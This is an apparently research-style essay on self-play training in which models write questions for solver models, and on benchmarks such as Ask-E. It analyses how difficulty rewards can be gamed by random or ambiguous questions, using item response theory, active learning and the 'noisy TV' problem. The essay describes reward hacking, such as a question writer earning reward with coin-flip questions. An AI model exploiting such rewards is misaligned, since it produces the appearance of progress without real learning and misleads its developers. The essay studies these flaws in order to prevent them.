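A deterministic program can also force the solver to guess. A few lines of arithmetic can scramble a number thousands of times and return the remainder after division by four. The program returns the same result every time, but a model that cannot carry out that many steps has to guess among four options. This example falls between a coin flip and tunnel vision, because a solver that could do the arithmetic would get the answer right.

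The check does not address ambiguity either. In one type of task, the solver sees half of a set of input-output pairs and a short message, and has to write a program that also fits the hidden half. If the visible pairs send 1 to 1 and 2 to 4, the rule could be x² or 3x − 2, which give 9 and 7 for a hidden input of 3. Zhao and colleagues recognise that many programs can fit the same examples, and they rely on the message to narrow them down. But they let the question writer compose the message without constraints.

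Despite these gaps, the check appears to be valuable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict program outputs, with and without a filter that admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output twice. With the filter, and with rewards based on the true output, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to 0.71. Without the filter, accuracy fell to 0.002, and the training pool had filled with programs whose output depended on Python's internal randomisation, the display of decimal numbers or side effects.

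Removing the filter also admits programs that fail to run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking for repeatable output. The writer's reward, as printed, also keeps rising as the solve rate falls to zero, so it favours unpredictable programs more strongly than an intermediate target would. A second experiment still supports the explanation. Pu and colleagues removed the filter in a small artificial language that cannot produce ambiguous outputs and kept the solver's reward tied to the true answer, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

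### Gains in spite of the flaw

In chess or Go, more self-play leads to better play. Wei and colleagues conclude that a game between a question writer and a solver is different, and that the writer should not get enough training to find its best strategy. They recommend grounding the writer's problems in large and varied real-world data, such as code repositories, and keeping the writer close to the approach in its original instructions. The writer can still learn useful skills within those limits, including passing the checks and roughly judging difficulty.

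Their own results suggest that this can work. Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 more complex problems. Throughout training, the model also scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests. Noise is unlikely to explain the gain on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error is about 2%. Random tests are also an unlikely explanation, because the question writer didn't write the benchmarks' tests, so much of the training must have involved genuine problems.

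*Socratic-SWE* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports a smaller gain for Self-play SWE-RL in its own experiments, 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified after three iterations. Self-play SWE-RL also plateaued earlier than the rival method.

We can't infer much from these gains about whether the difficulty reward is safe, because the reward seems to have contributed little to them. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with one that depended only on passing the checks, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that the writer can't learn enough from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard. The writer's instructions made a clearer difference. A plain request for bugs tended to produce trivial one-line changes and gave the worst results, while instructions to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes gave the best.

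Experiments with Absolute Zero support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the writer role untrained lowered the overall average by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* later compared the difficulty reward with giving the writer no reward of its own. The difficulty reward gave 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, compared with 55.0% and 48.0% without it, though the figures without it come from a single run. A writer that learns so little from its reward is also unlikely to learn how to exploit it.

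Longer training could change this. Wei and colleagues could not scale their method further because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. Bailey and colleagues ran their main experiment for 200 rounds and say they saw the decline in their writer's problems only because they trained for longer than earlier work had. Freezing the writer would avoid the drift, but they found that the solver then quickly learned all it could from the writer's problems.

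## Why varied answers do not show a gap in ability

Random and ambiguous questions can earn a difficulty reward because the reward relies on the inference that a question separates solvers' abilities if their answers differ. Pratt and colleagues draw this inference in the introduction to Ask-E, where they write that "answer variance reveals" whether the question writer has hit its target. A gap in ability does make answers differ, but so do guessing and conflicting conventions. We therefore can't identify the cause from the difference alone.

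Test designers, statisticians and researchers who build exploring agents have all dealt with versions of this problem. Their tools show where the inference from varied answers to a gap in ability fails, and why a convention split is much harder to detect than a coin flip.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has a standard family of models called *item response theory*. In the two-parameter model, a solver's chance of answering a question correctly is

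P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When a = 2, a solver one unit below the question's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, and a solver one unit above it succeeds 88% of the time. When a = 0.2, the same two solvers succeed 45% and 55% of the time. When a = 0, ability makes no difference and every solver succeeds half the time.

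Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this model to choose benchmark questions for language models. They rank questions by *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an answer pins down the solver's ability. In the two-parameter model it equals

I = a²·P(1 − P).

The factor P(1 − P) is the variance of the solver's result, which SPICE builds into its reward. It doesn't reflect the discrimination, so questions with the same variance can differ greatly in information:

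| Question | a | P | Variance P(1 − P) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, at the solver's level | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Steep, but easy for the solver | 2 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.19 |
| Shallow, at the solver's level | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Answers to the coin-flip question have the highest possible variance but give no information about the solver. Answers to the easy question with a steep curve have about a fifth of that variance, but they give three times as much information about the solver as answers to the shallow question at exactly the right difficulty.

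Ranking questions by P(1 − P) gives the same order as ranking them by information only if every question has the same discrimination. Test designers sometimes use models that assume this, but they check whether each question fits the model and investigate those that don't. A difficulty reward relies on the same assumption without this check, even though the question writer being rewarded can change a question's discrimination (a) as well as its difficulty (b).

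High variance does not by itself make a question more informative. For a response curve of any shape, the information is the square of the slope divided by the variance, P(1 − P), so for a given slope, noisier results are less informative. The variance appears as a factor in the two-parameter formula only because the slope of that curve is a·P(1 − P). If every solver guesses blindly among four options, each succeeds 25% of the time, so the curve is flat and the general formula gives zero information.

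Low discrimination is a familiar warning sign in tests for people. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), an educational dataset with 1.7 million student responses, lists guessing and ambiguous wording among the common causes. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions in language-model benchmarks have a wrong answer key.

### Variance within and between solvers

Estimating a question's discrimination takes answers from many solvers of different abilities. A simpler method needs only repeated attempts by a few solvers. Score each attempt 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not, and let each solver make the same number of attempts. The variance of all the scores together then splits exactly into two parts:

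pooled variance = mean variance within solvers + variance between solvers.

The variance within a solver with solve rate p is p(1 − p), and it measures how much that solver's own results change from one attempt to the next. The variance between solvers is the variance of their solve rates. Three constructed examples with two solvers each have the same pooled variance:

| Question | Solve rates | Pooled variance | Within solvers | Between solvers |
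|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Capability gap | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Convention split | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Separating the variance within solvers from the variance between them makes a coin-flip question easy to spot, because all of its variance is within solvers. This doesn't work for a question whose answer depends on a convention. If one solver always says there are 4 natural numbers below 5 and the other, counting 0, always says 5, the scores look the same as for a hard problem that one solver has mastered and the other can't do.

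*Beyond Uncertainty* gives an example of such confident disagreement. Two solvers each answer A in all ten attempts, and a third answers B in all ten. If A is the key, the pooled variance is 0.22, all of it between solvers. The paper treats this kind of disagreement as a sign of difficulty, but three models with fixed and conflicting conventions would give the same answers.

R-Zero and SPICE use a single solver, so their rewards depend entirely on variation within that solver, which is greatest for a coin flip. Ask-E does better because it compares two solvers. If W is the mean variance within the solvers and B the variance between them, and the solvers answer independently, a little algebra gives

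P(exactly one matches) = 2W + 4B.

Ask-E's criterion therefore gives variance between solvers twice the weight of variance within them. The chance of a calibrated result is 50% for the coin flip, 90.5% for the capability gap and 100% for the convention split. Writing questions to maximize this chance would favor a capability gap over a coin flip, but a convention split over both.

A question isn't necessarily faulty because the same solver gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Two equally able solvers may each solve a sound but difficult problem half the time, which is also how often they would guess a coin flip correctly. The difference would show only when a much stronger or weaker solver was tested, since its success rate would change on the difficult problem but stay at about half on the coin flip.

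### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty due to chance (*aleatoric*) from uncertainty due to ignorance (*epistemic*). Learning more can reduce only the epistemic kind. A solver that is unsure how many eight-letter strings avoid "AB" can work out the count, but no amount of skill will let it predict how a fair coin will land.

The distinction matters in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled so that it learns as much as possible from each label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a criterion for this choice, known as BALD. The program considers many settings θ of its model's parameters that are plausible given the data so far. It then scores a possible query x, with unknown answer y, by

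score(x) = H[y | x] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H[y | x] is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the average is the part that would remain if the program knew the right parameters. Their difference is the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters, or how much the program should learn about the parameters from the answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this criterion to learn about individual people's preferences, and notes that the criterion favours queries to which different parameter values give very different but confident answers.

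The same formula can score the three questions in the table above. Let θ stand for which of the two solvers is answering, and y for whether its answer matches the key. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for each question.

- For the coin flip, knowing the solver removes none of this uncertainty, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0.
- For the capability gap, a solve rate of 0.05 or 0.95 leaves 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71.
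- For the convention split, knowing the solver settles the result, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

BALD thus rejects the coin flip but gives the convention split the highest possible score. This is correct by BALD's own standard, because the result does show which solver is answering, but it distinguishes solvers by their habits rather than their ability.

Houlsby and colleagues also describe a version of the criterion for cases where only some parameters are of interest. It averages over the others, the *nuisance parameters*, before calculating the remaining uncertainty. Here ability would be the parameter of interest and convention the nuisance parameter. If half the solvers at every level of ability counted zero as a natural number and half didn't, knowing a solver's ability would leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about their answer, so the convention split would correctly score zero.

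This correction requires several solvers of similar ability that follow different conventions. Ask-E's final question goes to only two solvers, which may differ in both ability and convention, so their results can't show which difference matters.

Houlsby and colleagues also discuss an older criterion, maximum entropy sampling, which ranks examples by total uncertainty alone. Its designers intended it for problems where the noise is the same everywhere, so subtracting the noise would not change the ranking. Where noise varies, the criterion can lead a program to keep querying the noisiest examples. A reward based on one solver's solve rate has the same flaw, since it also measures total uncertainty without subtracting the part due to chance.

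### The noisy TV

Researchers encountered this flaw decades ago in agents that learn by exploring. A *curiosity-driven* agent receives a reward whenever it fails to predict what will happen next, on the theory that it has most to learn where its predictions are poor. If there is a television showing random images nearby, the agent can keep earning the reward by watching it, because it can never learn to predict the next image. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Schmidhuber in 1991, soon after he first used prediction errors as a reward. The first proposed solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

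Better prediction does not solve the problem, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. If events are random, even an agent with a perfect model of its environment earns an average reward equal to the entropy of those events, so it will seek out the most random ones. BALD subtracts this entropy.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, and did not see the effect in the games, so they built a test for it. They added a television to a maze of nine rooms with a reward at the far end, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly, although it sometimes succeeded consistently after long training.

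In their experiment, the agent could produce randomness at any time, just as a question writer can always ask for a coin flip. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information causes the same problem even when events are not truly random. The program that scrambles numbers and the SPICE question about a kiosk's colour are examples of this.

Later work treats the noisy TV as a fault in the reward, not a failure of the agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the TV as reward hacking because it maximizes the reward without teaching the agent anything valuable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) concludes that prediction error alone no longer measures an agent's lack of understanding where there is randomness. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) still uses the problem as a test, in a grid world where one half shows the agent 200 new random bits on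 every visit and the agent has to learn the other, predictable half.

When used to measure what a solver could learn, a solve rate near one half has the same weakness. The solver may be close to mastering a skill, or the question may not test a skill that can be learned.

### How selection concentrates faulty questions

A question writer can end up with many ambiguous questions without looking for them. As a hypothetical example, suppose it writes 1,000 questions, 2% of which are ambiguous by accident, and that half of the ambiguous questions hit the target difficulty, compared with 10% of the sound ones. Then 10 of the 20 ambiguous questions and 98 of the 980 sound questions hit the target. Ambiguous questions therefore make up 10 of the 108 accepted questions, or about 9%, more than four times their original share.

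The result depends heavily on how often sound questions hit the target:

| Share of sound questions that hit the target | Ambiguous share of accepted questions |
|---|---|
| 45% | 2% |
| 16% | 6% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 51% |

The top two rows are close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall success rates in Ask-E with and without probing. For a writer that skilled, selection barely increases the share of ambiguous questions. The problem is worst when the target is hard to hit, such as when both solvers are strong and nearly equal. Good new questions are also scarcest in those cases.

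Training repeats this selection. If each new batch of questions had the same mix as the questions accepted from the last one, and the hit rates stayed at 50% and 10%, the ambiguous share would rise from 2% to 9%, then 34%, then 72%. Real training changes a model much more gradually. It should also make the writer better at producing sound questions, which would slow or even stop the rise.

Selecting questions by how informative they are has the opposite effect. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models and used it to pick the most informative questions for each model they tested. In sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, the number with known labelling errors averaged 0.75 when the questions were chosen at random and 0.01 when they were chosen by information.

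These figures are for mislabelled questions, not ambiguous ones, so they don't show how well the method would remove ambiguity. The method also needs results from many models to estimate a question's discrimination, whereas Ask-E has to judge a new question from two solvers' answers and the key.

### Is the pattern of answers itself the target?

Pratt and colleagues respond to doubts about the answer key by arguing that the key in Ask-E doesn't have to be true, because the target is a pattern of answers across models and the key is part of that pattern. In an ordinary benchmark, they write, the key is an estimate of the true answer, so any error in it makes the score wrong. They illustrate their view with a teacher who looks only at how a class's answers are spread, and they accept that this approach allows some noise.

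The analogy is persuasive for many mathematical questions. A sound problem has one right answer and usually many possible wrong ones, so students who reach the same answer independently have probably reasoned correctly. When a solver and the answer-key model both find that 2911 strings avoid "AB", luck is a very unlikely explanation. Agreement is much weaker evidence when there are only a few plausible answers. Two models that pick "heads" or "tails" at random will agree half the time, and two that both say there are 5 natural numbers below 5 may just share the convention that 0 is a natural number.

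The teacher also sees answers from a whole class. If an exam question were ambiguous, the answers would probably form two large groups, and the teacher might notice the problem. In Ask-E, only two solvers answer the final question, once each. An answer that differs from the key could be a mistake or could come from a second reading of the question, and the result looks the same in both cases.

A more basic problem is that Pratt and colleagues treat the score as evidence of mathematical skill. This works only if producing the pattern of answers takes about as much skill as solving the question. They say it does, but the coin-flip question they list among their own limitations is a counterexample. If the pattern is the whole target, that question counts as a success, and the score measures a model's ability to make other models disagree.

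Their reply therefore answers only the objection that an answer key might be wrong. To answer the objection that a question might require no skill, they need evidence about the questions that models actually write.

### What would show a real gap

The simplest evidence is a result that repeats. Suppose that exactly one solver matches the key, and the researchers then put the same question to both solvers three more times with the key unchanged. Using the solve rates from the earlier examples, the probabilities are:

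| Result | Coin flip | Capability gap | Convention split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one solver matches on the first attempt | 50% | 90.5% | 100% |
| The same solver alone matches on all three repeats | 1.6% | 73% | 100% |

The first result is less than twice as likely with a capability gap as with a coin flip, so it is weak evidence on its own. The three repeats are about 47 times as likely with the gap as with a coin flip, but they don't help rule out a convention split. They also wouldn't reveal that a question asks for a random number if each solver always gave the same number, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it answered 47 every time.

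Over many questions, the stronger solver should win nearly all those that depend on a real gap in ability, but only about half of those decided by coin flips or by conventions unrelated to ability. In test design, a question that weaker test-takers answer correctly more often than stronger ones has negative discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) calls this reversed separation.

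Pratt and colleagues report that the stronger solver won most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibrated sessions. They do not require this for success, partly because a generally weaker model can be better at a particular kind of problem. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, report that OpenAI's o4-mini consistently came in the bottom half of 24 models on their tests of formal proof, despite a reported score of 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition. A win by the weaker solver is therefore no reason to reject a single question, though many such wins would cast doubt on a whole set.

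The ranking of the solvers should come from other questions, because otherwise the solver with more wins automatically counts as the stronger one. If fair coin flips decided four questions for each pair of solvers, and the solver with fewer wins counted as the weaker, that solver would win only 31% of the questions on average, and ability would seem to have influenced the results when it had not.

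Giving the same question to many solvers would provide the strongest evidence of whether it measures ability. If it does, the success rate should rise from the weakest solvers to the strongest. With 20 solvers and one attempt each, if a fair coin decided each result, every solver above some level would succeed and every solver below it would fail on about one question in 55,000. If ten solvers followed each of two conventions, regardless of ability, the ten strongest would all follow the convention used in the answer key on about one question in 185,000.

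Real results would rarely be so tidy, since able solvers make mistakes and weak ones are sometimes lucky. A more practical measure is the correlation between solvers' scores on one question and their scores on the whole test. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines discrimination in classical test theory this way. Pratt and colleagues could calculate something similar for the 50 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote without probing, because they tried each one on every pair of solvers.

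A positive correlation can still mislead if the solvers' habits are related to their ability. Eight of Ask-E's 20 boundary solvers are Qwen models, and five of those have at most 8 billion parameters. If those five shared a convention that neither the answer key nor the larger solvers followed, the weaker solvers would fail more often, and the question would seem to measure skill. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* warns of a related problem, in which patterns across language models can correlate with a question's discrimination among human students without reflecting the differences in proficiency that discrimination is meant to measure.

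To find out why solvers gave different answers, researchers would have to look at the question itself. They could state the missing assumption, for example that zero counts as a natural number, and ask again. Solvers that disagreed only about the convention should now give the same answer, while a solver that lacks the skill to solve the problem should still fail.

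## Requiring several answer keys to agree

If a question has no right answer, a model that answers it twice may well contradict itself. Under the *key agreement* rule, a question therefore counts only if several independently produced answer keys match.

In May 2026, Pratt and colleagues suggested requiring several models to agree on each answer. Since August, the Ask-E benchmark has instead sampled one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three times at a temperature of 0.7. Pratt and colleagues argue that requiring agreement deals directly with the coin-flip question, because it rejects questions "without a single stable answer".

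Asking one model three times and asking three models once both require three answers, but they catch different faults. The pass rates below are calculated from the rule and do not appear in any of the papers.

### What three keys remove

Suppose a question has k equally likely answers and m keys guess independently. The first key can be anything, and each of the other m − 1 keys matches it with probability 1/k, so

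P(all keys agree) = (1/k)^(m − 1).

Three answer keys agree on the result of a fair coin flip 25% of the time. When they do, exactly one of two guessing solvers matches them half the time. A coin-flip question therefore meets the difficulty target in 12.5% of sessions, down from 50% with one key. Random questions with more possible answers meet it even less often.

| What the models guess | Success with one key | Three keys agree | Success with three keys |
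|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a coin | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Rock, paper or scissors | 44.4% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Suit of a playing card | 37.5% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Roll of a die | 27.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | 18% | 1% | 0.2% |

Each additional answer key would halve the coin's success rate again. At a success rate of 12.5%, a writer that asked only for coin flips would score about half as well as the weakest model in the benchmark results.

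This penalty depends on whether the benchmark counts rejected sessions. Half of the coin questions that pass still come out as calibrated, so a benchmark that dropped the rejected sessions would put the coin's success rate back at 50%. Pratt and colleagues report the success rate across all sessions, so in Ask-E a rejection lowers the writer's success rate.

### When the key has a habit

Language models rarely guess evenly. If the key model answers heads with probability q, three samples agree when all are heads or all are tails:

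P(three samples agree) = q³ + (1 − q)³ = 1 − 3q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the key model's own answer, so the rule rejects questions in proportion to how much that model's answer varies between attempts. The answer varies very little when the model has a strong habit of giving one answer. On a question with two possible answers, exactly one solver matches the key whenever the solvers disagree, so the success rate is the pass rate multiplied by the chance of disagreement.

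| Key model's favourite answer | Three samples agree | Success if the solvers disagree half the time | Success if they always disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of replies | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 70% | 37% | 18.5% | 37% |
| 80% | 52% | 26% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% | 36.5% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The habits that researchers have measured fall well inside this range. GPT-4o answered heads 85% of the time, so three samples would agree on 62% of coin questions. Even when asked for a number from 1 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91% of its replies, so three samples would agree at least 75% of the time. If Gemini 3.1 Pro has similarly strong habits, the rule removes far fewer coin-flip questions than the fair-coin calculation suggests.

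The pass rate also depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 turns a 70/30 preference between two one-word answers into about 77/23, which raises the pass rate from 37% to 47%. Reasoning before the answer may lower the pass rate, since it brought GPT-4o closer to an even split. At a temperature of zero, a model gives almost exactly the same reply every time, so taking three samples is no better than taking one.

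The extreme case is a question whose answer depends on a convention. If the key model always counts zero as a natural number, all three of its samples will give 5 as the number of natural numbers below 5. The question passes, and the session succeeds whenever the two solvers follow different conventions. Requiring three samples to agree therefore leaves such a question's success rate the same as with one key. Pratt and colleagues describe the questions they filter out as lacking a "stable, unambiguous answer", but repeated sampling tests only for stability, and each model can give a stable answer to an ambiguous question.

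A related problem arises when the key model also writes the questions. Pratt and colleagues allow this but require separate instances, so that the writer cannot influence its own scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro fills both roles in one of their five evaluations. A separate instance still has the same weights, and presumably the same conventions. If the writer drafts a question with an unnoticed assumption, the key model is likely to make the same assumption all three times.

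### Keys from different models

Three models with opposite habits would disagree on many of the questions that three samples of one model would agree on. In Zheng and colleagues' English coin tosses, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time, so three samples of it would agree on 60% of coin questions. Three samples of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would agree on nearly all of them. One answer each from GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Claude that always answered tails would agree on about 5%. The choice of models matters, because Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen 3.6 Plus all mildly favour tails and would agree on 33%.

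The advantage is largest for convention splits. Suppose a fraction c of all models follows one convention and the rest follow another, and each model is perfectly consistent. If the three keys and the two solvers are different models picked at random, then

- the solvers disagree with probability 2c(1 − c),
- the keys agree with probability 1 − 3c(1 − c),
- the question succeeds with probability 2v(1 − 3v), where v = c(1 − c).

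This product is at most one sixth (16.7%), which it reaches when about 79% of models share a convention. With a key from one model, sampled any number of times, the success rate is 2v, which can reach 50%. The one-sixth limit exists because the writer needs models that differ enough to split the solvers, but models that differ that much will often produce conflicting keys too.

Probing weakens this protection. A writer that has already seen the two solvers give different answers needs only the keys to agree. If 90% of models share a convention and one of the solvers doesn't, the keys agree 73% of the time. Such a question is slightly more informative than a coin flip because it tests whether a solver follows the usual convention, but it doesn't test whether the solver can do the mathematics.

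### How far different models are independent

These figures assume that each model's conventions are independent of the other models'. That is doubtful, because models learn from overlapping data and often from each other's output. There is now considerable evidence on a closely related question, whether models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture chose the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies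 and architectures differed.

The last finding is a problem for key agreement, because the accurate models people would choose to write the keys are also the ones whose errors overlap most. If strong models also tend to share conventions, three of them could agree on one reading of an ambiguous question while smaller solvers read it another way. The question would pass, the smaller solvers would be marked wrong, and the difference in scores would look like a capability gap.

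Overlap within a company already matters in Ask-E, where a Gemini model supplies the key and three of the 20 boundary solvers are also Gemini models. In 51 of the 190 pairs, one of these three is matched with a solver from another family. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the key for others, the key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. In those 51 pairs, a convention common to Gemini models would favour the Gemini solver every time, and sampling the key three times would not reduce the bias.

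Other researchers have expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Their subjects are *judges*, models that assess or classify text, and not models that solve mathematical problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and the standard formula for n equally correlated votes gives

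n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between judges. According to the paper, the discount also applies to correct votes, so a unanimous verdict from all ten counts for no more than 3.51 independent votes.

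We can estimate what correlations of this size would do to the agreement rule. Take a question with two answers, each favoured by half of all models. Among any three keys, either all three pairs agree or exactly one pair does. If two keys have a correlation of ρ, a given pair agrees with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and it follows that

P(three keys agree) = (1 + 3ρ)/4.

| Source of the three keys | Correlation ρ | Evenly divided convention splits that pass |
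|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0 | 25% |
| Models as correlated as the ten judges | 0.2 | 40% |
| Models as correlated as the nine judges | 0.39 | 54% |
| One model with fixed habits, sampled three times | 1 | 100% |

Correlation therefore removes much of the advantage of using different models, but not all of it. Even at the higher figure, different models would reject nearly half of the convention splits that one model lets through. This is an extrapolation, because the correlations come from errors on questions with known answers, and conventions may be shared more or less widely than errors. The solvers would also share some conventions, which makes an ambiguous question less likely to split them.

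Models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

A more direct approach is to compare the models' outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together. A large saving means the answers share many patterns. They corrected for character frequency so that the measure reflected the order of the text. They then tested whether the measure predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, where each model attempted every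 question five times.

Pairs of models with more similar texts did share more errors, though only modestly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 among the least similar. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning made almost no difference. Tieman and Markou had already allowed for wrong answers that attract models in general, so the raw overlap between two models would be larger than these figures. A benchmark designer could use such a measure to choose key models and might cut the excess overlap by about half, but even the least similar pairs would still share more errors than expected by chance.

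### The cost for hard questions

Requiring unanimous answers also rejects sound questions. Suppose the key model solves a difficult problem 70% of the time, and two of its wrong answers almost never match. Three samples will then agree only if all three are right, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7³). A writer whose question split the solvers perfectly would still fail in about two sessions out of three.

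The pass rate drops quickly as the key model becomes less reliable. It is 86% for a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, 73% at 90%, and 51% at 80%. At 63%, a sound problem passes as often as a fair coin. A question whose answer depends on a convention passes every time if the key model always picks the same convention, so the rule can favour an ambiguous question over a sound but hard one.

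Requiring the keys to agree limits Ask-E to scoring questions that the key model can answer reliably. Pratt and colleagues write that the key model only needs to be as capable as the solvers, because it answers questions and doesn't write them. That was reasonable with a single key, but a model needs to be more capable to produce several keys that all agree. If the key model and the better solver each solve a problem 70% of the time, a session with three keys succeeds at most 24% of the time (0.7³ × 0.7), even when the weaker solver always fails. With one key the limit would be 49%.

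Pratt and colleagues report that disagreement among the keys currently ends at most 1% of any writer's sessions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently answers nearly all of the questions consistently. But they plan to add stronger solvers as models improve, and questions that separate those solvers will be harder for the key model too. Unless the key model improved at the same pace, requiring agreement would begin to discard the questions most useful to the benchmark.

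Using different models as answer keys discards even more hard questions if some of the models are weaker. Three samples from a model that solves a problem 95% of the time agree on the right answer in 86% of cases. If two of the samples come instead from models that solve it 85% and 70% of the time, the figure falls to 57%. Designers therefore have to balance catching convention splits against keeping hard questions, which is easiest when they have several comparably strong models.

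### Majority votes

One compromise is to accept the answer that most of the keys give. For the problem that a model solves 70% of the time, at least two of three keys are right in 78% of cases, so the majority key is slightly more accurate than a single one. All three are right in only 34% of cases.

But requiring only a majority of the keys to agree removes most of the protection against random questions. With three keys and two options, at least two keys always agree, so even a question with a random answer always passes.

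| Question | One key | Two of three keys agree | All three keys agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Random digit from 0 to 9 | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Convention split, one model sampled three times | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Convention split, three independent models, evenly divided | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Sound problem, each key right 70% of the time (share with a correct key) | 70% | 78% | 34% |

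Voting in self-play often requires even less agreement. R-Zero uses the most frequent answer as the key, however few votes it has, so a question with no correct answer still gets a key.

Chen and colleagues sample four answers to each question and reward the question's writer unless the answers all agree or all differ. A question answered by flipping a fair coin would therefore earn the reward 87.5% of the time, and one answered by choosing rock, paper or scissors at random would earn it 96% of the time.

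These systems could not simply require a unanimous vote. The votes are the solver's own answers, so a unanimous vote means a solve rate of 100%, and the writer gets no reward for a question that easy. Requiring unanimity can work only if the answer key comes from somewhere other than the attempts used to measure difficulty.

Chen and colleagues considered having the question writer supply the answer. They rejected this for problems such as arithmetic, where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, because the writer and solver share weights and are equally prone to error, so agreement between them would be unreliable evidence. The same objection applies to Chen and colleagues' majority vote. They acknowledge that their method cannot correct a model that keeps converging on the same wrong answer, and that nothing in the system checks whether the questions are reasonable.

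Voting across different models does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

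Another alternative to a strict rule is to give uncertain keys less weight. In *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model assess its own questions and answers, and they shrink a training update when the model's word-by-word probabilities show that it was unsure of the assessment. Every accepted example keeps at least a tenth of its full weight, so hard questions are not thrown away. They warn that confident assessments can still be wrong, particularly on ambiguous problems. The method is unlikely to help with convention splits, because a model that always follows one convention will usually be confident about it.

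### Training without the rule

Ask-E requires answer keys to agree only in the benchmark. In training, the question writer's single answer remains the key because, Pratt and colleagues explain, using one sample keeps the reward fast to compute. A run of 200 steps with 256 sessions each needs up to 51,200 keys, and requiring three keys instead of one would triple that number.

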